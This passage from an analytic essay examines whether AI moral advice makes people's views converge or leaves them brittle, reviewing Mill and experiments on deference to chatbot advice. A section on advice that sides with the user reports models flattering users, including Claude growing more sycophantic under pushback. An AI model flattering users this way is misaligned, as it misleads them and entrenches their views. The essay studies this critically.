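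The first claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. People need to test their reasons against difficult cases and objections, but they do not need an opponent who believes the other side. An AI assistant might give users such a test by describing the father's offer and waiting for an answer, but not by simply telling them that slavery was wrong. The test matters more on questions such as euthanasia, where both sides have strong reasons and it is easier to believe Mill's estimate that most of the case consists of answering the opposition.

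Mill's second claim, that the meaning fades, is mostly false for slavery. School lessons, films and the memoirs of people who escaped have shown what the word means in horrible detail, probably more than a debate would. But they cover a narrow range of cases. People who think of chains and plantations may not think of slavery when a neighbour's housekeeper never goes out, gets no pay and has had to hand over her passport. Learning about a wider range of cases would help them recognise it, but arguing with a defender of plantation slavery would not.

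The claim that survives these objections is that people need varied examples to keep understanding what a moral belief means. An AI assistant can supply any number of them, and it would probably identify the housekeeper's situation at once if someone described it. But people have to suspect that something is wrong before they ask, and someone who has always relied on the assistant to recognise such situations may walk past the house every day without suspecting anything.

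The third claim was about conduct. The belief that slavery is wrong does seem to affect what people do, since hardly anyone would buy a person even if they could get away with it. But law and custom make that an easy rule to keep. When acting on the belief would mean giving something up, people behave more like Mill's Christians. For example, people who hate slavery still buy cheap shirts without asking whether forced labourers made them.

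People may have acted more on their opposition to slavery when it still had defenders. In the 1790s, while Parliament was debating the slave trade, many British families gave up sugar from the West Indies. This fits Mill's claim that a belief needs opponents, but campaigners had also told those families exactly what to stop buying. A campaign against forced labour could also tell people what to stop buying today, even if nobody defended forced labour.

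A moral belief needs some connection to action, and controversy is only one way to create it. AI advice about a user's own decision has that connection from the start, because the user is about to act. A general opinion that a student takes from an assistant for an essay lacks that connection, and it could easily become something everyone repeats without acting on it.

The slavery case counts most clearly against the fourth claim, that undisputed beliefs give way easily. If a clever stranger gave these people an argument for slavery they could not refute, very few would change their minds. They would assume it contained a mistake. Mill might accuse them of holding the truth as a superstition, but that seems unfair. Someone who reads an apparent proof that one equals two is right to reject it before finding the faulty step, because they have better reason to trust arithmetic than the proof.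 However, a slaveholder in 1800 may have felt just as certain, so this defence is available only to people who have good reasons for their belief.

Other views have proved less secure. Lang says progressives long accepted Mill's own principles of free speech as orthodoxy, until critics raised problems such as hate speech and implicit bias. The principles now seem to be in retreat, and Lang finds it ironic that Millian liberalism was itself at risk of becoming a dead dogma. But these critics had substantial arguments, so the retreat does not show that undisputed beliefs give way to weak arguments.

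Mill's fourth claim is defensible only as a possibility. A belief without opponents may be brittle if nothing else supports it. The belief that slavery is wrong has the support of laws, habits, disgust and the memory of a long public fight, in which Stephen's father drafted abolition legislation and his grandfather campaigned against slavery. A moral view that spread through private conversations with AI systems would begin with none of this support, so the firmness of the belief about slavery is poor evidence that an AI-formed agreement would last.

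People's narrow picture of slavery is a weak point even in the agreement that it is wrong. A government that wanted to tie foreign workers to a single employer would deny that its scheme was slavery rather than defend slavery.

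## Whether AI advice makes moral views more alike

AI advice makes people's moral views more alike only if the assistants they consult give similar answers and people move towards those answers. The assistants don't all have to agree. Comscore's estimates of each assistant's share of American prompts imply that two prompts chosen at random would have gone to the same assistant about 35% of the time. Even if every company's model answered some moral question differently, the views of each company's users might still become more alike, which would divide the country into a few large camps.

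### How far the assistants agree

Researchers have found that AI assistants show little agreement on verdicts in everyday moral cases, and a good deal more on values and tone. Two assistants might both tell a nurse to report a colleague who steals painkillers, one because patients could suffer and the other because nurses have a duty to follow the rules. They would agree on the verdict but not on the values behind it. If they both sympathised with the nurse but recommended opposite things, they would agree only in tone.

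Van Nuenen reports that a 2025 study with Sachdeva found low agreement between models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas, although each model was consistent in its own moral stance. A user who asked one assistant similar questions would probably keep hearing the same outlook, but might not after switching assistants.

Models also differ in how they classify a problem. Four models sorted van Nuenen's relationship posts into 70 categories, and all four agreed on only 17.8% of the posts. One post came from a 19-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups, whose boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. One model filed it under boundary violations, which implies that the boyfriend is harming her. The others chose neutral labels, such as family conflict. The 17.8% figure probably understates how much the models agree, because some categories are similar and models that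 label a post differently may still reach the same verdict.

The four models gave advice in much the same way regardless of the labels they chose. They comforted and hedged where Reddit's commenters urged action. The gap between human and model advice was wider when the commenters were more united. It doubled as van Nuenen raised the required share of commenters favouring leaving from 50% to 80%.

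Models are less cautious when deciding who should get a kidney. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a comparison between leading models and people who had judged such cases in earlier studies. The models prioritized very different patient characteristics than the people did and showed little of their indecision. Hedging may therefore depend on the kind of question, since models offer sympathy to a distressed person asking about a boyfriend but give a firm answer when choosing between patients.

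Shared values among AI models are easier to find than shared verdicts. The three models that Chen and colleagues tested, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all favoured kindness and connection least out of four broad values. All three also gave more weight to security in dilemmas from a women's advice forum and more to growth in dilemmas about careers. However, only DeepSeek's model put achievement significantly above security.

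A shared preference like this is weak evidence of how often models reach the same verdict. Suppose two models each choose growth over kindness in 60% of the dilemmas where the two conflict. They would always agree if they chose growth in the same dilemmas, but they would agree only 20% of the time if each chose growth whenever the other chose kindness. Even then, both models would tilt many users' decisions toward growth.

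Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, also found a common direction, with each company's models at their own position. The study used moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed the theory partly to explain why liberals and conservatives disagree. Kirgis had 21 models from six companies rate 116 short descriptions of behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis then compared the models' ratings with ratings from a representative sample of Americans, published in 2015.

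The models ranked kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as the public. On average, though, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the public's ratings and put less weight on loyalty and authority. Kirgis calls the findings preliminary because there were few questions and responses, and some of the gap could come from changes in American opinion since 2015.

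The models that van Nuenen, Chen and Kirgis compared are all older than the assistants most people now use. If the trend Kirgis found has continued, current models are even further from the average American of 2015, but not necessarily closer to one another.

Assistants could also narrow people's moral views by mentioning the same few considerations, whatever they recommend. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reviews evidence that models from different companies increasingly produce similar text, mainly because of training after the first stage. In one study it cites, 27 models produced a much narrower set of claims than basic web searches did. The paper's own experiments deal with proposals for tackling climate change, and moral questions may be different. But if the pattern holds, two assistants could give a man opposite advice about moving his father into a nursing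 home and both leave out the sister who would otherwise have to do the caring.

### Two chatbots with different principles

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people move towards a model's moral outlook. It used two chatbots made from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. One argued from moral rules that people must not break (deontology), and the other judged actions by their overall consequences (utilitarianism).

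Participants judged whether a harmful act was appropriate in each of 20 dilemmas. In ten, the harm would produce the better outcome overall, so the two approaches conflicted. In the other ten, a similar harm would do less good, so it was inappropriate under both. The second set was needed to distinguish participants who accepted harm because they cared about outcomes from those who simply didn't mind harming people.

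Process dissociation turns each person's answers into two scores that can rise or fall separately. The outcome score is the share of harmful acts the person rejects when outcome-based and rule-based judgment both condemn them, minus the share they reject when the two approaches conflict. The rule score is the share they reject when the approaches conflict, divided by one minus the outcome score. For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both approaches condemn and four of the ten on which the approaches conflict has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a rule score of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

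In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, before answering. They averaged about 49 exchanges each. Two weeks after the discussions, they answered alone again.

The two groups started with similar scores. Straight after the conversations, the group with the rule-based chatbot had rule scores 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group's, and the group with the outcome-based chatbot had outcome scores 0.98 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around their average. A difference of 0.98 means that a person picked at random from the outcome-based group would have a higher outcome score than a person picked at random from the other group about three times in four. After two weeks, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 for rule scores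 and 0.73 for outcome scores.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had absorbed the arguments and were not merely going along with the chatbot. That may be right, but participants answered the same 20 dilemmas as before, and some may have remembered their answers. Nobody had argued against their new views in the meantime, so the study does not show that those views could withstand counterarguments.

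The experiment partly supports the premise that AI advice makes moral views alike, because it shows that a chatbot can move its users towards its own outlook. But the two chatbots had different outlooks, so two groups that had started with similar views ended up further apart. If half a country used each chatbot, the country would become more divided. Views would converge only if the models moved users in similar directions.

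People who had talked to the same chatbot did not become more alike either. The figures below, from Lyu and colleagues' study, are standard deviations, so a smaller number means the group's members were closer together.

| Chatbot and score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, rule score | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Rule-based, outcome score | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
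| Outcome-based, rule score | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Outcome-based, outcome score | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

All four were higher two weeks after the conversations than before. Perhaps some participants adopted the chatbot's outlook wholeheartedly while others ignored it. The scoring method may also be partly responsible, because it divides by a small number when someone's outcome score is high, which makes the rule score erratic. With only about 60 people in each group, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. But the averages moved a long way, and there is no sign here that individuals' views became more alike.

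The second study tested whether the conversations affected the political views of 274 American participants, some of whom answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. Users of the rule-based chatbot had rule scores 0.77 standard deviations higher than this group's, and users of the outcome-based chatbot had outcome scores 0.67 standard deviations higher. Everyone then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. The chatbots had not argued for or against any of these policies.

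Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each chatbot had changed these ratings by changing people's moral scores. They estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by raising people's rule scores, lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for each of the eleven. The estimated drop in agreement was 0.52 points for a right to abortion, 0.44 for compulsory vaccination, and 0.31 for allowing any method, including torture, when interrogating terrorists. These estimates assume that the change in moral scores caused the change in political views. The experiment could not establish this because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, not the scores.

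No single political party would oppose all of those policies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are especially afraid of being responsible for a wrong, and that voting for something new feels riskier than leaving things as they are. If so, people's opposition to torture after the conversations came at least partly from caution about change. If torture had already been legal, the same caution might have counted against a new policy to abolish it.

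The higher outcome scores produced by the outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect on any of the policy ratings. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because people who all care about consequences can still expect different ones. Two neighbours might both come to judge a gun law by how many lives it would save but still disagree about the number. AI advice could therefore make people's moral principles more alike without making them agree about what to do.

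### Influence without trust

Lyu's participants had agreed to discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot, whereas in ordinary life people can ignore advice from a machine they distrust. But distrust seems to reduce the advice's influence less than one might expect. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a summary in *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal*, describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI advisors, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

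The range of countries matters because a worldwide agreement would have to include people with very different moral traditions. The study suggests that AI advice can influence people in many such places, but it would make moral views more alike across countries only if the assistants gave the same advice in each country.

Landes and colleagues found the same gap between trust and influence. Their participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy, but AI advice on everyday dilemmas persuaded them just as much. That result alone doesn't show whether they followed the AI's reasons or only its recommendation. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between human and AI advisors. In the last study, people made a decision, received advice and then decided again. They were much less likely to stick to their first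 decision if the advice opposed it, whether it came from a human or an AI.

An AI assistant that is only as persuasive as a person can still have a larger effect on moral agreement, because it can push millions of people the same way. A persuasive grandmother advises perhaps a dozen people, and other people's grandmothers tell them different things. The effect on agreement depends on whom people would have asked instead. Friends and relatives often share the views of the person asking, so replacing them with an assistant could weaken agreement within a family or a church while strengthening it between churches.

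People sometimes prefer AI advice to human advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with the columnist's on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. This need not contradict the 12-country study, since someone can distrust AI advisors in general and still like a particular piece of advice.

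Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gives a reason to doubt that AI advice changes what people do. Participants made a donation decision with real money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and the chatbots gave more facts and more often stated an opinion. But the donation decisions did not differ between the three conditions. Human advice had no effect either, so conversation may rarely change this kind of decision. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who change their answers to imaginary dilemmas will also change their behaviour.

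### Advice that sides with the user

Cheung's participants also found the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisors. Flattery may leave people who disagree as far apart as before. In a test that van Nuenen cites, models tended to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back, which suggests that the people with the firmest views may hear the least disagreement.

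An example shows how much flattery is needed to stop users' views from converging. Two users rate the acceptability of assisted dying on a scale from 0 (never acceptable) to 100 (always acceptable). One starts at 20 and the other at 80. The assistant's default answer is 60, and each user moves halfway towards whatever answer it gives. If it answers 60 to both, they move to 40 and 70, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30.

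Suppose the assistant shades its answer halfway towards each user's view, telling the first 40 and the second 70. They move to 30 and 75, so the gap is still 45 points. If it repeats each user's own view, the gap stays at 60. To widen the gap, it would have to give answers more extreme than the users' own views. Mild flattery therefore slows convergence without stopping it. It may still do harm that the scale does not show, by making users more certain of the views they hear repeated.

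People could also choose assistants that already agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* studies how people choose among AI advisors that match their own decisions and reasoning to different degrees. It cites earlier research showing that people tend to take advice from advisors who seem similar to them, and that they examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Kirgis found differences between models, with those from xAI, Meta and DeepSeek closer to the average American's ratings than the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If users learned of such differences and chose assistants accordingly, assistants might come to resemble newspapers with known political leanings.

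Flattery can keep people from agreeing about who is right in a quarrel, but it does less to keep them from thinking about the quarrel in the same way. Suppose two brothers fall out over their mother's will, and each asks an assistant who is in the right. Each hears that his feelings are understandable and that he deserves respect, so each becomes surer of his case. The brothers are no closer to agreement, but their moral outlooks have grown more alike, because both have learned to see the quarrel as a matter of personal boundaries, where their mother might have called it a matter of duty.

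### What a measurement would need

None of the experiments described here measured whether a whole population's moral views were becoming more alike. Lyu and colleagues suggest that AI models could change how moral outlooks are distributed in a population over time, but they compared small groups over three weeks. Chen and colleagues leave the effect of models' shared values on users to future research.

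A study of convergence would have to measure how much people differ, because an average can move without people becoming more alike. Suppose support for a law rises from 40% to 60%. The chance that two people picked at random agree about it is 52% both before and after. If support rises from 60% to 80%, that chance rises to 68%. An average can also stay the same while people converge, for example if strong supporters and strong opponents both move towards the middle.

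If moral views follow a bell curve, a study comparing people who use AI for advice with people who don't would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference in the standard deviation. The same people would have to answer the same moral questions several times, over years if the effect builds up slowly. The questions should cover both public issues and private disputes, since flattery is likely to matter more in the latter. Participants should give reasons as well as verdicts, so that researchers could tell whether people were adopting the same values while still disagreeing about what to do.

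Finding a comparison group is the hardest part of testing whether AI advice makes moral views more alike. People who use chatbots every day differ from people who never do in age, education and much else, and both groups watch the same news. Researchers could pay some non-users to start asking an assistant for advice, but the comparison group would still see AI answers in search results and hear about them from friends.

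A change in a model's default advice would make a better test. If a company released a version that gave different advice about euthanasia, researchers could survey its users and people who used other assistants, and compare how each group's views changed after the release. They would need to start the survey before the release, and the company would need to tell them when the default changed.

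## Whether people grasp the reasons or take the AI's word

The argument's second premise is that people who take a moral view from an AI neither grasp the reasons for it nor encounter the arguments against it. This premise would be false if they usually understood the assistant's explanations and found them convincing.

### What it takes to understand a moral view

Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is usually reliable, so Eleanor believes her. The example comes from the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills, and many philosophers find Eleanor's behaviour odd. They would not object if she had taken her friend's word on whether animals can suffer. But if the friend is right about meat, Eleanor has learned a moral truth, and it is hard to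 say what is wrong with that.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, offers the answer that Eleanor has gained knowledge without understanding. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of what farm animals suffer. To understand why it is wrong, Eleanor would have to be able to do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out from the animals' suffering that eating meat is wrong;
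4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as eggs from caged hens;
5. pick out the suffering as the reason, if someone tells her only that eating meat is wrong;
6. find the right reason in the similar case, if someone tells her only the verdict.

Hills compares these abilities to practical skills such as swimming, which people have to practise because they can rarely learn them just by hearing an explanation. On this account, even a user who got a full and correct explanation from an AI assistant would still have to try it out on other cases.

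Hills gives two reasons why understanding matters. It helps people judge new cases correctly, and it lets them do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to has acted rightly, and he may mean well, but he did not act for the reasons that make it right. Only the first reason bears on whether an agreement would last, since a campaign like the one for torture presents people with a new case.

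Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app that reliably answers moral questions. He thought something would be wrong with relying on it, but he didn't think a lack of understanding was the whole explanation. One of his characters, Ursula, has no moral theories and explains herself badly, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Another, Urkel, has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic judgments from the app and reasons flawlessly from there. Ursula seems the better person, even though she would fail most of Hills's tests and Urkel would pass most of them.

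Howell concludes that the problem is one of character. A person's belief from the app may have no connection to what they feel, notice and want. They might know they should give money to the poor but feel no inclination to do it, much like Mill's Christians. Hills replies that a belief someone takes on trust can fit with the rest of their outlook, and that trusting a reliable person could be a first step towards seeing things for oneself.

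If Howell is right about Ursula, a person can hold a moral view well without being able to state its grounds, so the second premise sets the wrong requirement. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, also thinks Hills's account is too narrow. She argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that personal experience can be important for gaining it. But a user who has only read an assistant's answer doesn't have the feelings Ursula has or the explanations Hills requires.

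Howell also separates moral deference from deference about facts. A user who accepts an assistant's word that pigs can suffer, then draws the moral conclusion independently, is treating the assistant like any other source of information. Deference is troubling when the user takes the moral conclusion itself on trust.

### The case for taking someone's word

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks moral deference doesn't deserve its bad reputation. In one of her examples, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new classmate, and Susan can't tell whether it has become bullying. She is inclined to excuse them because they are her friends, and thinking about it longer may only help her find better excuses. She does well to ask someone who has no stake in the matter and accept the answer.

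Some people are also better than others at spotting unfairness or cruelty, just as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a trainee misses. By relying on the doctor's judgment, the trainee gets better at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks people can learn moral distinctions in the same way, which would make deference one route to understanding.

She agrees that Eleanor has gone wrong, but thinks this is because the question is controversial. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so one friend's opinion is poor evidence, and another friend might have told Eleanor the opposite. If someone bought a painting that might be a Monet and the experts were divided, picking one expert and believing him would also be a mistake, even though the question isn't a moral one.

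Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues that deference is sometimes a duty because, other things being equal, people ought to reduce their risk of acting wrongly. Suppose a woman judges a certain kind of moral question correctly 70% of the time and knows an advisor who is right 90% of the time. If she relies on her own judgment, she is three times as likely to do wrong, and it is hard to see what entitles her to impose that risk on other people. Enoch accepts that deference still feels wrong, and traces the feeling to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgment. People feel those emotions in response to particular things, such as an animal's pain, and a bare verdict leaves those things out.

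Sliwa and Enoch show that a person can be right to defer, but not that the person could defend the view a year later without access to the advisor. The second premise can therefore be true even if nobody does anything wrong by taking AI advice.

### Three experiments with everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues looked for two signs that people were deferring to an AI. They checked whether advice influenced people more when they thought well of the advisor, and whether a recommendation without reasons influenced them as much as one with reasons.

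In Study 1, 189 people in Britain read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice. Some participants always read advice for the selfish option, and others always read advice for the generous one. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy.

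Participants marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read generous advice, and the supposed identity of the advisor made no detectable difference. The estimated difference between the two advisors was 2 points, but the margin of error was about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice, so the result doesn't show that they had equal influence.

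Study 2 tested whether an AI's record affects its influence. Its 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then asked questions of "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave some participants sensible answers and the rest useless ones. One person who asked about teammates not doing their share got a reply about interpretive dance and potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the sensible version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33.

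Everyone then saw advice from AdviceAI on the dilemma they had judged at the start, and judged it again. The advice actually came from Study 1, so its quality did not depend on which version of AdviceAI they had used. Selfish and generous advice pushed judgments 24 points apart among people who had seen sensible answers, and 29 points apart among those who had seen nonsense. That difference could easily be chance, but the results make it unlikely that the bad record reduced the AI's influence by more than about 5 points.

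People might ignore an advisor's record because they are weighing the arguments, and a good argument is good whoever makes it. Or they might simply go along with advice that looks sensible. Study 3 tried to separate these explanations. All 663 participants used the sensible version of AdviceAI and then saw it recommend the selfish option. In the laptop dilemma, some of the advice gave reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for and that the uncle would probably understand. A second form gave only the recommendation and restated the facts of the dilemma to fill the space. A third gave absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and may feel undervalued, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the sale.

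People's judgments moved about 7 points towards the selfish option after the bare recommendation, and about 7 points away from it after the absurd reasons. The good reasons had no detectable advantage over giving no reasons.

Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to AI case by case, swayed by the recommendation itself unless the advice contains an obvious sign of error. They think people check moral advice the way many people check AI-written code, closely enough to see that it probably won't fail but not closely enough to know whether it is right.

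Participants mostly denied that AdviceAI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer. Those who read the good reasons said more often that the advice had made them rethink, although their judgments had not moved detectably further. In an earlier study of ChatGPT's advice, most participants thought they would have judged the same way without it, according to an interview published by the University of Southern Denmark. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read. Researchers therefore cannot rely on people's own reports alone to find out whether they weigh an AI's reasons.

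### The man on the bridge

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl independently reached a similar result in *Justification optional* (2026), the published version of *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, participants read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", and for some participants they removed the argument. They analysed answers only from the 1,269 people who could afterwards correctly identify the advisor and the advice.

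The figures below, from their study, are the percentages of people who judged it right to push the man.

| Advisor and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

If the argument mattered, the two columns should be further apart in the rows that include it. For ChatGPT, they are 43 points apart with the argument and 54 without it. Chance could explain why the gap was larger without the argument, but the argument is unlikely to have added more than two or three points.

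This is firmer evidence than Study 3 provides. The averages that Landes and colleagues report imply that the good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. The 3-point gap may be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of 7 points, which would mean that adding reasons doubled the effect of the advice.

Krügel and colleagues think that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, take advice as an easy way out, and look for a justification afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT attributed less moral authority to their advisor than the others did, but rated the same words as more plausible. The researchers suggest that people who could not tell themselves they had followed an authority told themselves they had followed a good argument. Another possible explanation is that people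 expected little from a chatbot in May 2023, when the experiment took place, and so rated its advice generously.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) also concludes that people use moral advice to save effort. But one of its results conflicts with the idea that people will accept any recommendation. In nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice to follow moral rules influenced people's decisions, while advice to go by the outcome had little effect, though both came with an explanation. In the bridge experiment, however, most of those who read advice to push the man thought pushing him was right, though most people normally think it wrong. Perhaps people check advice quickly and more readily accept advice that agrees with ordinary morality, and the advice to push happened to pass that check too.

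### Reasons that people already had

Participants may have supplied the missing reasons themselves. Selling the laptop online obviously brings in another $100, and the bare recommendation even repeated both prices. The argument for pushing the man, that five lives are more than one, is just as obvious. If readers of the bare advice filled in these arguments, both groups were weighing much the same reasons, which would help explain why they gave similar answers.

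This cannot be the whole explanation, because in Study 3 people already knew about the extra $100 when they first judged the dilemma, and the recommendation still changed their answers. It might have made them think again, or made them feel that they had permission to take the money. Someone who would like the money but feels bad about letting an uncle down may be glad to hear that it's all right to take it.

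Participants may have taken the advice as permission to be selfish, which is a particular worry because Study 3 used only selfish advice. Landes and colleagues chose it because it had moved people further than generous advice in Study 2, by an average of 22 points compared with 15. But participants in Study 3 began well on the generous side, averaging 25 on a scale from −50 to 50, so they had more room to move towards selfishness. Many of the moral views that AI advice might spread are demanding, such as that people should give up meat or pay more for their clothes. People may want reasons before they accept such advice.

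A better test would use a dilemma in which the deciding reason is hard to see. Suppose a man is thinking of cancelling a debt that his brother owes him. The best reason not to is that their sister owes him the same amount and has gone without a holiday for three years to pay it back. Participants would read about the sister in the middle of a long description of the family, where most would miss why she matters. If the AI's advice moved them as much when it said only "don't cancel it" as when it explained about the sister, they would probably be deferring to the AI.

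Study 3 also provides little evidence about how people respond to ordinary bad arguments, because talking laptops and squirrels are easy to reject. Advice is more dangerous when it is fluent, plausible and mistaken, such as the claim that a promise to an uncle doesn't count because nobody signed anything. Even the "good" reasons in Study 3 included the convenient assumption, unsupported by the dilemma, that the uncle would understand, yet the advice still worked.

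### Longer conversations and newer models

In all these experiments, people read a few sentences of advice about somebody else's problem and could not question it. A user who asks an assistant about her own father's care can object, describe what the doctor told her, and ask what would change the answer. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that what other people tell us can give us moral understanding if the exchange is cooperative rather than mainly deferential, and a conversation like hers looks closer to the cooperative kind. The effects of the long discussions in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues partly lasted for two weeks. Landes and colleagues suspect the effects of their own short advice would fade sooner.

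The models were also old. Newer models may give reasons that deserve more attention, and people may consider them more carefully. But newer models are less likely to produce the nonsense that put people off in Study 3, so a user who checks only for nonsense would have even less cause to stop and think.

### What people have grasped afterwards

Knowing why someone changed their mind doesn't tell us whether they understand the reasons later. Howell defines deference partly by what sustains a belief, and a belief first accepted on someone's word can later rest on reasons. One participant might have accepted AdviceAI's recommendation at once and understood the reasons for it later, while another might have found the reasons convincing and then forgotten them.

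Researchers could turn Hills's list into a test of what people had grasped. A few weeks after the advice, they would ask participants to explain their view of the laptop sale in their own words, and then ask about changed versions of the case. In one, the uncle might have already given away his old computer because he was relying on the promise. In another, he might have known that the laptop was worth $300 and kept quiet. The researchers would compare people who had read a reasoned answer, read a bare recommendation, or looked into the question for themselves. If Hills is right that understanding comes from practice, the last group should do best, and those who had read the reasoned answer might do little better than those who had read the bare one. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, raise a related danger, that people who rely on machines for moral advice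 will lose moral skills. Neither Landes's experiments nor Krügel's tested for either effect.

Another part of the premise is that people don't meet opposing arguments. The experiments are weak evidence on this point because the researchers chose one-sided advice. Krügel and colleagues mention that by the time of their study ChatGPT recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer recommended either choice. Users of an assistant that sets out both sides meet the opposing arguments, if only in a sentence or two. But if they read advice only closely enough to check that it isn't nonsense, they may take in the objections no better than the reasons.

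Wolff has more encouraging evidence. In one of the four studies, participants saw advice from a human and an AI at the same time. When the two disagreed, people went by the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, whichever advisor it came from. Disagreement between advisors may therefore lead people to compare what they say, which a single confident answer does not do.

The second premise is therefore probably true of short, one-sided answers, at least in the sense that their reasons do little to change people's minds. It is less certain that people who change their minds this way don't know the grounds for their new view, since on a simple question they may already have known the reasons. The evidence on long conversations about a user's own life is too limited to support a conclusion.

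People also defer to human advisors. In the bridge experiment, a human's advice was as effective without an argument as with one. If people have always taken much of their morality on trust, the second premise is true of many moral agreements that formed without AI, some of which have lasted for centuries.

But deferring to AI could hide disagreement. If Eleanor asks two friends about eating meat, they may well disagree, and she will learn that the question is open and that she had better think about it. Two AI assistants with the same default view will give her the same answer, and she may take the second as confirmation of the first.

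## Whether unchallenged beliefs give way under attack

Since about 1960, psychologists have been testing something close to Mill's claim that undisputed opinions give way easily. They take a belief that almost nobody questions, attack it, and measure how far people's confidence in it falls.

Someone who becomes less sure that torture is always wrong after hearing a good argument is being open-minded, so a fall in confidence alone does not show that a belief was brittle. To tell the difference, researchers would have to attack the same belief with a good argument and a bad one. Suppose people start out 90% sure. If the good argument brings them down to 70% and the bad one only to 88%, they are responding to the quality of the argument. If both bring them down to 70%, the belief is brittle. If they stay at 90% whatever they hear, they hold the belief as what Mill called a superstition, and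 it will probably last.

False information complicates this test because people often cannot check it. When a belief depends mainly on facts, such as the belief that a medicine is safe, people can reasonably become less sure of it after reading a false report that looks reliable. But the invented story about the foreign intelligence service would not settle whether torture is wrong even if it were true.

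### Beliefs raised in a germ-free environment

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire, in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compared people with unchallenged beliefs to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but has never built up resistance. McGuire thought that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments, which leaves them very confident and badly prepared. He expected this to be most true of cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared in a society that people almost never hear them attacked.

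He chose four health beliefs that American college students treated as truisms: that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, that penicillin had been of great benefit to mankind almost without exception, that people should brush their teeth after every meal, and that they should see a doctor at least once a year. The 168 participants, all University of Illinois students, thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability. They read passages of about 600 words, underlined the main point of each paragraph, and later rated their beliefs from 1 to 15.

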